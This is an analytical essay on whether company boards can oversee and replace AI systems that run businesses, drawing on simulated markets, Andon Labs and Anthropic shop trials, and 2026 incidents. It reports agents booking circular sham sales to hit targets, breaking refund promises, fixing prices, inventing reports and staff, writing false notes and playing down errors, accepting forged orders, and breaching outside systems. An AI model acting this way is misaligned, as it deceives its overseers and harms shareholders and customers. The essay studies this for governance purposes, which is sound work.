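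The researchers also tried a target of $8,000 in net income. At first, they let the roasters value unsold stock at the price paid for it. Two Astra agents then each sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. Each kilogram had originally cost about $7, so each agent recorded a profit of almost $12,000 and listed the kilogram it had bought as a $12,000 asset. One roaster then refused real orders from both retailers, because filling them would have meant roasting the expensive kilogram.

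The table shows how many runs out of three included a circular trade at an inflated price.

| Running Roaster B | Revenue target | Profit target, stock kept at purchase price | Profit target, stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Astra proposed a swap to Sonnet 5.5 on the first day. Sonnet 5.5 had the same revenue target but declined, saying that the revenue would have "no real economic substance". Both companies must agree to a circular trade, so an honest trading partner can protect a company's shareholders without knowing it. The runs with two Astra agents suggest that two companies run by the same model may lose this protection.

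Revaluing the stock at market prices removed most of the profit from these trades, and they became rare. But the two Astra agents exploited the new rule. Towards the end of the run, they stopped selling their best coffee to retailers and sold it to each other at the highest price the rule allowed. The researchers counted only trades far above normal prices, so the last column probably understates how much the agents manipulated their results.

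A one-sentence warning was more effective. When the researchers told the agents that an external auditor would review every transaction, or that booking revenue without economic substance was fraud, the inflated trades disappeared in all three runs. The agents instead pursued the target by selling real coffee below cost. Roaster A's revenue fell to about $17,300, short of the target, and it lost an average of $2,065 with the audit warning and $3,896 with the fraud warning. To prevent such losses, a board would have to change the target as well as forbid the fraud.

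Astra need not have had goals of its own to produce these results. It was given a badly chosen target, threatened with replacement and allowed to choose its methods. Human managers have inflated sales under similar pressure.

### Could a board have found the trades?

Sugiura and colleagues did not test whether someone reading only the accounts could spot the trades. A careful reader would have had some clues, because most of the revenue had brought in no cash and each roaster was owed almost exactly as much as it owed. In the profit version, one kilogram of coffee accounted for $12,000 of the stock. But a board pack might give only total revenue, profit and stock, and a chart of revenue against the target would have looked excellent.

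Directors would need the price, quantity and buyer for individual sales. If an auditor only asked the buyer to confirm the sale, the buyer would truthfully do so. Real accounting rules might not allow the companies to count these swaps as revenue, but someone would first have to identify them as swaps.

The agents' messages were much more revealing than the accounts. Astra told its rival, "My board evaluates revenue only", and explained that both companies would record revenue on delivery, so anyone who read the message would have understood the plan. But the agents had little reason to be discreet, because the simulation had no directors and nobody asked them to explain their results. The experiment is therefore evidence that some current models will inflate results under pressure, but it provides little evidence about whether they would hide this from a board.

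The researchers could count the trades because the simulator recorded every proposal and sale, a record that a board would not have. The counts are not enough to estimate how often such trades would happen in real companies. A model that accepted them in a third of runs would still have about a 30 per cent chance of refusing in three runs out of three. Real companies also deal with banks, regulators, courts and long-standing customers, any of which might deter or expose a fraud. But a real market has far more than one potential partner, so an agent that was refused could ask someone else.

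### Keeping the books

Other tests measure whether AI can keep accurate books when nobody gives it a reason to cheat. In 2025 Penrose, a New York AI company, tested this with AccountingBench, using a year of financial data from a real software company. The models had to close the books at the end of each month by reconciling the records and calculating the final balances. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models were typically within 1 per cent of human accountants' balances after the first month, but they did worse as the year went on.

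Mistakes can build up because each month starts from the previous month's balances. Directors could not tell from the size of an error whether a model misread a document or invented an entry to make the books balance, so they would have to look at the entry itself.

The models in that test are now old. In 2026, the accounting-software company DualEntry tested 19 models on 101 tasks, including the monthly close. The best model was 77.3 per cent accurate, according to Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting*. DualEntry sells the kind of controls it says AI needs, so it has an interest in the models getting modest scores.

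*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested work one step earlier, using invented bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. Six models had to turn each bundle into ledger entries, cite the documents behind every entry and produce a balance sheet. GPT-5 did best, producing an exactly correct balance sheet about 46 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Flash got about nine in ten of the easiest cases right and almost none of the hardest.

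Even when Gemini 3 Flash chose the right accounts and amount, it cited the wrong documents for 52 per cent of entries. Stronger instructions about citations barely helped. A director who used their right to inspect records might therefore check a correct figure against the wrong invoice, or accept an incorrect figure because it came with a reference.

In 230 of the 710 bundles, the documents contradicted one another, and the right answer was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet. Together, the six models recognised that something was wrong in about 80 per cent of attempts. The researchers then showed some models where their balance sheets disagreed with their own ledger entries, which raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three models. But for one of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate at identifying contradictory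 documents fell by 52 points.

These were probably honest errors, since the models had nothing to gain by hiding a contradiction. The feedback drew their attention to a mismatch in the totals, and they tried to fix it. A board that insisted only on balanced books might get them, but be told less often when documents conflict.

### Finance chiefs that did nothing

Han, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, gave 11 models control of the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The lender began with $15 million in cash and failed if it ran out. Each month the model could close the books, try to raise money or do nothing. It could check market conditions and the cash balance at any time, but only closing the books produced an accurate picture of the company.

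Only 16 per cent of the runs lasted the full 11 years. The best model, the small Qwen3.5-9B, survived in four out of five runs and averaged a score of $78.8 million, based mainly on revenue and remaining cash. Two experienced finance professionals took the same test. Both survived, with an average score of $152.2 million.

The professionals closed the books in 94 per cent of months, while GPT-5.4 took no action in 99 per cent. It examined the company at the start, relied on increasingly outdated information for about two years, and then ignored the company's condition until the cash ran out. A much larger version of Qwen kept making forecasts but never closed the books.

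Neither model was deceiving anyone or serving a target, since running out of cash meant a score of zero. The test dates from March 2026, and newer models may do much better. But in *MerchantBench*, a 2026 simulation of online shops, some agents also gradually stopped acting. The best AI set-up ended the year with 27.3 per cent of the human participants' average net assets.

A board could detect this kind of failure quite easily by asking when the company last closed its books. It would be harder to detect if the AI workforce kept producing confident monthly forecasts, as the larger Qwen model did, and the directors mistook them for results.

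### Vending machines and broken promises

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, runs the best-known business simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model manages a vending-machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs. In a version called Arena, several models compete for the same customers.

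Claude Opus 4.6 ended its simulated year with $8,017, Gemini 3 with $5,478 and GPT-5.2 with $3,591, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. In a more recent competition between three models, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). That figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the models were competing with each other.

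Andon Labs had told models in these tests to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance, and some of the misconduct clearly served that target. Opus 4.6 promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then kept the money because "every dollar matters". In Arena, it agreed with a rival to fix the price of bottled water. In the later competition, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Given that instruction, these tests, like the coffee targets, show what models do when they are told to pursue a single number.

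Cheating was not always the best way to win. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Arena with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). But Altman was praising his own company's product, and in the coffee market an OpenAI model proposed the false sales and an Anthropic model refused them. A board therefore shouldn't rely on a model provider's reputation, or on tests of an earlier version, to predict how its AI workforce will behave.

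Directors also could not find such conduct by reading everything the system did. One run takes about 2,000 turns, according to a slide from Andon Labs in AI Engineer (2026). At a minute per turn, reading one run for a single vending machine would take 33 hours, about a seventh of the time that Spencer Stuart's public-company directors spent on a board in a year. A customer who never received a refund could alert the board much sooner, but customers who bought water would probably never know that its price had been fixed.

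## Field reports from businesses run by AI

In June 2025 Anthropic described a shop that one of its models had been running in the company's San Francisco office, with a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The shop was the first phase of Project Vend, an experiment with Andon Labs that took the vending-machine test out of simulation. The customers were real people, and many enjoyed trying to fool the model.

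### Project Vend

The manager, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging platform. Andon Labs' employees refilled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, acted as the wholesaler.

The shop lost money, most sharply when Claudius bought metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. One employee questioned its 25 per cent discount for Anthropic staff, saying that staff made up 99 per cent of its customers. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. An owner who had read only the announcement would have thought the discounts had ended.

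Its records were unreliable too. On 31 March 2025 Claudius made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and the next day it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its internal notes then described a meeting that never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. An investigator who trusted the notes would have found a neat but false explanation for the episode.

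Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and extra machines in New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

It gives less credit to the new chief executive, a second AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets for Claudius and had to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled while store credits doubled. In one message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was $12,350.80. Anthropic thought that the business might have become profitable in spite of Cash, which "shared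 many of the deficiencies and blind spots" of Claudius because both ran on the same model.

Neither agent noticed a problem when an engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the plan. One message was enough to correct the mistake, but the agents relied on an employee who happened to know about the law to catch it.

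### What the operator could see

Andon Labs watched its agents far more closely than a board watches a company. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it then had seven vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000, a small enough business that its staff could read almost every exchange with a customer. Other AI models monitored the agents' reasoning, tool use and messages to one another. To save money, Andon Labs showed these monitors only short stretches at a time, and they often could not tell whether an agent was telling the truth. It therefore ran another model over longer stretches afterwards. It also gave the agents a place to write notes, told them the notes were private, and read them.

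Some of the agents invented evidence when the founders asked the sort of question a director might ask:

| Question or request | What the agent supplied | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the latest monthly safety inspection report | A link, an inspection date and a finding of no fire hazards | No report |
| Who makes sure that prices are fair? | A four-person pricing team, with names and a compliance officer | No team |
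| How do you place orders with Amazon? | A detailed description of an internal purchasing tool | No tool |

The founders were not deceived because they knew the right answers. A director who did not know them might have accepted the inspection report. In the first two cases, the agent's reasoning showed that it had no document and no names to give, so someone reading it could have caught the problem. Andon Labs expects that more capable models could learn to keep their real motives out of any text they know people will read. In the third case, the agent did not admit the invention even after a founder threatened to shut it down.

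These models are now old, and Andon Labs attributes almost all of the deception to eagerness to please. It saw no agent refuse to be shut down or try to get around a decision by its AI chief executive. The trials are therefore evidence that a company's records can be false even when no agent has a hidden goal, but they are a poor guide to how an AI workforce with such a goal would behave.

Eagerness to please also cost money, at least on paper. One agent sold $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. By its own count, it had taken on about $493,000 in costs against $40 in revenue. After someone questioned whether this was sustainable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled orders.

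### The forged board papers

Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal try both versions of the system in their newsroom. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* says that Claudius lost more than $1,000 within three weeks and gave away nearly all its stock. Adding Seymour Cash helped only briefly. Staff forged a board resolution, and both agents reportedly accepted it. Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* says that the people running the trial ended it after three weeks.

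Those accounts are second-hand, and the customers in that trial were trying to break the system, but the operators report similar mistakes about who was in charge. Someone copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a human still had to approve the purchase. Another agent set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer its chairman. At Anthropic, Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir had been elected chief executive, based on a colleague's unsupported claim about how people had voted. The overseers had to return the job to Cash.

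A human manager who receives a strange resolution can telephone a director whose voice and habits they know. An AI workforce would receive text, images and sound, which are easy to fake, so it could require a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any computer can check. Suppose a company has five directors, each with a 2 per cent chance of having their key stolen in a given year. If an order needs one signature, the chance that a thief could forge an order that year is almost 10 per cent. If it needs three, the chance is about one in 13,000. These figures assume that the thefts are independent, which would be untrue if the AI workforce ran the computers on which all five directors kept their keys.

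Directors can approve an order without understanding it, and their signatures prove only who approved it. Someone who could not steal three keys might still get the directors to sign an order by slipping a paragraph into a 220-page board pack.

A company's AI systems might also make the opposite mistake and reject a genuine order. A misaligned workforce could claim that an unwelcome instruction looked forged, and the Wall Street Journal's trial would make the excuse sound reasonable. The board could have its bank, or another system outside the workforce's control, check the signatures on large payments. It could also have the AI systems require strong proof for any order that spends money or removes a control, but immediately obey any order to pause, which the directors could confirm later. A hoaxer could then halt the business for an hour, which a shop could tolerate but a hospital might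 not.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs' next two businesses had premises and human employees. The company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent based on Claude, $100,000 and a company credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). The rent alone totals $270,000 over the three years, so Andon Labs risked more than it gave the agent to spend. The founders said they would monitor every interaction.

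Luna described its powers in Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*. It said that it ordered stock and changed employees' shifts without asking anyone, but went to "the Board" (presumably Andon Labs) about broken tools, missing capabilities and strategic doubts. So it decided what its owners needed to hear. It made one of its worst mistakes in scheduling, which it handled alone, when it assigned nobody to work for three days. Judging from a founder's remarks in ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence*, it then wrote messages playing the mistake down.

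Luna also said that it could technically dismiss staff. In August 2026 it dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna had to be reminded of the attendance policy it had written. It is uncertain how far the dismissal was Luna's own decision. Fortune (2026) notes that Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Andon Labs' team handles personnel matters.

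The same article put the shop's losses at about $13,000 and gave Luna's estimate that the shop needed about $500 a day in sales to break even. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reported that the shop was still losing money in September. By then, Andon Labs had said it was opening up its platform, so owners who know much less about AI may soon run similar businesses.

The Stockholm café opened in mid-April 2026 under Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini. Andon Labs gave Mona a lease, a budget and what PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) called "full operational authority". An Andon Labs employee told Euronews (2026) that Mona applied for the permits, advertised for baristas, interviewed candidates by telephone and chose whom to hire.

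The boom did not last. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening but had less than $5,000 left of its original budget. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much to run as customers paid. Plenty of cafés run by humans fail too, so the losses are weak evidence about Mona's ability. But an owner who judged the café by its first two weeks, when curiosity brought people in, would have been badly misled.

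The baristas found many of Mona's mistakes. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' description of orders for 120 eggs, when the café had no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff displayed the strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers. A visiting owner could learn more from that shelf than from a page of purchasing figures, but a company where AI systems also did the baristas' work would have no staff to set one up.

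### Skyfall's three companies

In July 2026, Skyfall AI, a start-up founded by the team behind the AI company Maluuba, said it would buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI take over pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations step by step (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described this as real authority to double the firm's revenue. Dagens PS's *Köper hela företaget* gives the deadline as six months and quotes Skyfall's technology chief, Kaheer Suleman, as saying that humans should always remain responsible to some extent.

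By 9 November Skyfall had bought three businesses and put a system called Steve in charge of them. Monthly revenue had risen by 127.7 per cent at one, and at another it was 3 per cent below its level at purchase, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. The first figure exceeds the target, but it doesn't measure profit, and a very small firm can double its sales with a few new customers or a brief advertising campaign. The Stockholm café is a reason to wait longer before judging.

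Skyfall AI calls Steve the world's first AI chief executive, but says that a human owner still sets the direction and makes the critical decisions. This arrangement is closer to an AI-run corporation than an AI-run vending machine is. However, Skyfall is both the owner and the developer, so it can inspect Steve in ways that an ordinary board could not. It also wants to sell Steve, which gives it a commercial reason to publish good results.

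### How late companies learned what their agents had done

AI developers have also lost track of agents in their own tests and training. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

The table compares that case with three others from 2026. The details of the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, come from OpenAI's technical report. The details of Anthropic's breaches come from Anadolu Agency and an Anthropic post of 31 August, and those of the September incident come from the Press Trust of India.

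| Incident | When it happened | Who brought it to light | When the developer knew | What the developer stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI told the government on 10 September | August | Unclear |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July | 20 July | The agents involved; later, some training for two weeks |
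| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July | By 30 July | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier kinds of training for several weeks |
| OpenAI agent in training contacts an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI reported it by 25 September | By 25 September | That training run, then other training and tool use by its most capable models |

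OpenAI took between six and eleven weeks to learn about the Medicare portal. A board that met every month would have met at least once in that time without hearing about it. In the Hugging Face case, the victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents had probably carried it out. There was plenty of evidence, but nobody acted on it in time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

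The developers were much better at making corrections. They could halt a training run or cancel a test within days of deciding to, partly because no customers depended on either. A halt would cost far more at a company whose AI workforce was filling orders and paying wages.

An ordinary company would probably also be slower to detect such acts than OpenAI or Anthropic, which build these models, employ specialists in their misbehaviour and can examine how they trained them. But some of the agents were taking tests of their hacking skills, which few companies would give the system that does their purchasing, so the cases cannot show how often an AI workforce would do something similar.

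They probably also understate the delay, because the table can include only acts that somebody has discovered, and the ones that take longest to find are the most likely to be missing.

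## Whether a board can replace its AI workforce

Dismissal is a board's strongest remedy, but in an AI-run corporation the directors would have to dismiss the AI workforce, not just the chief executive. Most companies would probably rent that workforce from a model provider, and a board could end the contract with one letter. It would then have to keep the company running, which boards also struggle to do after dismissing humans.

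### Two attempts to fire one chief executive

Market Basket, a New England grocery chain with 90 stores and more than 30,000 employees, has fired Arthur T. Demoulas twice. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) upheld the second dismissal and explained how the first was reversed.

In June 2014 a new board majority dismissed Demoulas for failing to give it information. Employees walked out, customers stayed away and many suppliers refused to fill orders. The company lost hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue and nearly went bankrupt. The revolt ended when Demoulas and his three sisters agreed to buy out the rival branch of the family for $1.6 billion, and he got his job back.

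New directors later had the same trouble with Demoulas. He was the only manager who came to board meetings, and when a director asked him to bring the head merchant, he replied that he was the head merchant. The directors learned that the company had bought a site in Maine only minutes before the public found out. But the business was thriving, and one director privately gave him an A for managing it and a D for his stewardship of the family that owned it.

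By 2025 three outside directors held a majority on the board, and they feared another walkout. One of them sounded out a possible interim chief executive. They hired lawyers and public relations firms, and formed an executive committee that excluded a fourth director, who they thought would warn Demoulas. They suspended Demoulas and his closest allies with pay while other executives ran the business. Two of the suspended managers still visited more than 25 company sites to rally support, and the company obtained an injunction against them. The board dismissed Demoulas in September and made the finance chief interim chief executive. Laster found that the company was performing well and that the board was now getting information on time.

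The law gave these directors wide discretion. Laster held that they acted rationally and in good faith, even though they had not verified the reports of a planned walkout. The ruling guides boards on using executive committees and acting without advance notice to the chief executive, according to ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required*. Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) adds that good process often decides such cases. An AI workforce has no legal claim to its job, so a board could probably dismiss it on suspicion alone.

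In practice, the directors depended on insiders who would talk to them and on executives who could run the stores. An AI-run corporation might have neither. The directors also had to hide their plans from only one colleague. A board whose email and minutes were handled by AI systems would need phones, computers and lawyers from outside the company.

### OpenAI's five days

OpenAI's board had no such preparation when it dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and supplier of computing power, learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the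 board.

A law firm's review later concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The board could legally dismiss him, but too few people were willing to work for it afterwards. Employees also stood to lose money, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares.

AI systems would not threaten to resign over a share sale, but their users might object to losing them. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A company could face similar complaints if it replaced an AI workforce that its customers liked. The model provider would also have more power than Microsoft had, because it would control the workforce directly.

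### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office had trouble leaving Horizon, its branch accounting system, even after the system was widely known to be faulty. It began introducing Horizon, which was supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed shortfalls, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted hundreds of them. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the subpostmasters struggled to get the data that might have provided that evidence.

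In 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, could cause false shortfalls in branch accounts. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, concluded in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the early version could make such errors. The Post Office was accusing the people who contradicted Horizon of stealing, so it had a ready reason to disbelieve them. An AI workforce's clean record could discredit a complaining customer or supplier in the same way.

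The Post Office had already abandoned an attempt to replace Fujitsu's Horizon system with one from IBM. It later planned a replacement of its own for 2025, but the estimated cost rose to about £1 billion and the date slipped by years. More than 11,000 branches had to keep trading, so the Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract.

A rented AI model should be easier to replace than an old system, because it needs no special equipment in thousands of branches. But much of the difficulty of replacing an old system comes from the rules and exceptions built up inside it over the years, and an AI workforce would accumulate those too.

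### Models withdrawn in 2026

Three disputes in 2026 affected customers' access to AI models, with very different amounts of warning.

| Dispute | Who acted | Warning | What customers could still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US agencies' use of Anthropic's models, February | President Trump | Six months for the Defense Department | Other providers' models |
| Claude Fable 5, June | The US government | None | Anthropic's other models and those of its rivals |
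| OpenAI's models in Cursor, August | OpenAI | 76 days | Other providers' models, and OpenAI's through other routes |

The June case was the most abrupt. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but considered the technique minor. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

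Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about two and a half weeks. According to RANE (2026), it would now fall back to another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding and debugging. A company that had tested its processes on the original service would have had to test them again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a fragile truce, so customers could not rule out another interruption.

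Customers also had to find out where they had been using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised them to look for systems that still pointed to Fable 5 and for providers that still routed work to it through other platforms. It warned that switching to another model did not remove the need for a compliance review. Moving to a rival's newest model might not have helped either, because the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

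These accounts give the dates of the suspension but not how long customers took to switch or what broke when they did. The disruption was also milder than losing a whole AI workforce would be, because Anthropic's other models kept working.

Cursor, a tool for writing software, had more time. SpaceX bought its parent company in August for $60 billion, and the change of control allowed OpenAI to cancel its contract. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI proposed a shutoff date of 12 November, which gave the longest notice in the contract, and said it would not supply future models. OpenAI did not trust SpaceX to respect its terms of service.

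Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served only about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Users could also have reached the models through their own OpenAI accounts or a cloud company. Cursor could stay fairly calm because it already used several providers. A company that ran 95 per cent of its work on OpenAI's models would have had 76 days to move that work elsewhere.

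The shutoff never happened. OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a new agreement on 2 December, giving Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to OpenAI's latest models. The episode therefore shows how quickly a provider can threaten to cut off a customer, but not what would stop working if it did.

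In February the US government tried to stop using Anthropic's models, much as a dissatisfied board might try to replace its AI workforce. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department use the models without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using them but gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out, so even an organisation with its resources apparently needed time to switch. A federal judge temporarily blocked the order in March, so the case did not fully test whether a customer can switch.

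### What an exit plan must contain

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and most other financial firms to prepare for the loss of a technology supplier since January 2025. If an outside service supports a critical or important function, the firm must have an exit strategy that allows for the supplier's failure, a decline in quality or the end of the contract.

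The firm must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting the business. The contract must require the old supplier to keep providing the service through an adequate transition period. Before signing, the firm must also consider how hard the supplier would be to replace. The board is ultimately responsible for managing these risks.

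These duties would suit an AI-run corporation in any industry, and a rented model would normally count as a technology service under DORA. But a transition period would not have kept Fable 5 running, because the government had forbidden Anthropic to supply it.

DORA is also mainly about continuity, so a handover would look like a complete success even if the old AI workforce had been hiding product faults and its replacement kept hiding them. If the AI workforce wrote the plan for its own replacement, the directors should have an outsider try to follow it.

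### Replacing an AI workforce step by step

Suppose the directors of a pump manufacturer suspect its AI workforce of hiding faults from them. They need a second provider, preferably one that has been doing a small share of the real work for some time. If the second provider's model already handles a tenth of the orders, the company knows the connections to its bank and warehouse work. The directors should also check which model the second provider uses, since a product with a different name may run on the same model as the current workforce.

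Replacing an AI workforce also requires records that people and other software can read, such as contracts, complaints, payments and the workforce's logs. Someone outside the company should receive copies every day, because a workforce that expected to be dismissed could alter the originals.

Process knowledge is harder to move. An AI workforce includes instructions, stored notes, small programs and working arrangements with suppliers, as well as a model. A successor might learn from the notes why one supplier gets paid early, but it might also pick up the old workforce's goals. Claudius, the AI that ran Anthropic's office shop, had notes of a meeting that never happened, and a new model taking over would have had no obvious reason to doubt them. Instead of relying on such notes, the company could keep plain written procedures for its essential work and check them with suppliers and customers.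 If the second provider's model can run one product line for a week using only those procedures, they are probably good enough.

The old and new systems can run in parallel, receiving the same information while only one of them acts. Suppose they disagree on 3 per cent of 10,000 decisions in a month. Reviewing those 300 disagreements at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. Reviewers who look only at disagreements will miss any fault that both systems share, so they should also examine some decisions on which the systems agree.

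Running the old and new systems in parallel suits cases of honest mistakes or badly chosen targets. It is dangerous if the board suspects deception, because the old workforce stays in control for another month and has a reason to behave well during the comparison. The directors would do better to suspend the workforce first, following the order of events at Market Basket. They can still compare the two systems by having the new one work through last year's cases from the outside copies. The company may lose sales during the suspension, and a hospital or power station could not safely suspend everything at once.

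Someone other than the old workforce or the new provider should judge whether the new system is better. The pump company could ask an independent engineer to take apart 50 returned pumps and compare the faults with what each system reported. The board should agree in advance what result would make it reject the new system.

Finally, the company has to cancel the old workforce's passwords, payment authority and access to suppliers' systems. Ending the contract for the model does not stop programs the workforce left running.

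### Easier to swap than staff?

I think a company can replace a model much more easily than a person if the problem is price, poor service or an error peculiar to one model. It can test five candidates on the same 10,000 old cases, start a thousand copies of the best one in a day and pay no severance. Providers also release new models so often that the company may get plenty of practice at switching.

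The argument that a board can replace its AI workforce is less convincing when the problem is a misaligned model. Providers train their models on similar data by similar methods, so a replacement may have the same fault. Suppose one model in ten has a particular fault. If providers' faults are unrelated, a board that replaces a faulty model has a 10 per cent chance of getting another with the same fault. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the fault comes from something all providers share, the chance of getting it again is 64 per cent (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1).

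A board that considers only the company's money should replace the workforce if

(1 − q)·H·T > C,

where q is the chance that the replacement has the same fault, H is the yearly cost of the fault, T is the number of years it would otherwise continue, and C is the cost of switching. Suppose the fault costs $20 million a year and would last three years, and switching costs $30 million. If q is 10 per cent, the board can expect to save $54 million and should switch. If q is 64 per cent, the expected saving is about $22 million, and a sensible board would keep a workforce that it knows to be faulty.

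Preparation can change that decision by lowering C, the cost of switching. If the company already uses a second provider and has written down its procedures, switching might cost $10 million, and the board should then replace the workforce even if q is 64 per cent.

Testing can lower q. If a test catches 80 per cent of faulty models and passes every sound one, a candidate that passes has about a 26 per cent chance of having the fault, and switching is worthwhile even at $30 million. But the test has to work even if the model recognises it as a test.
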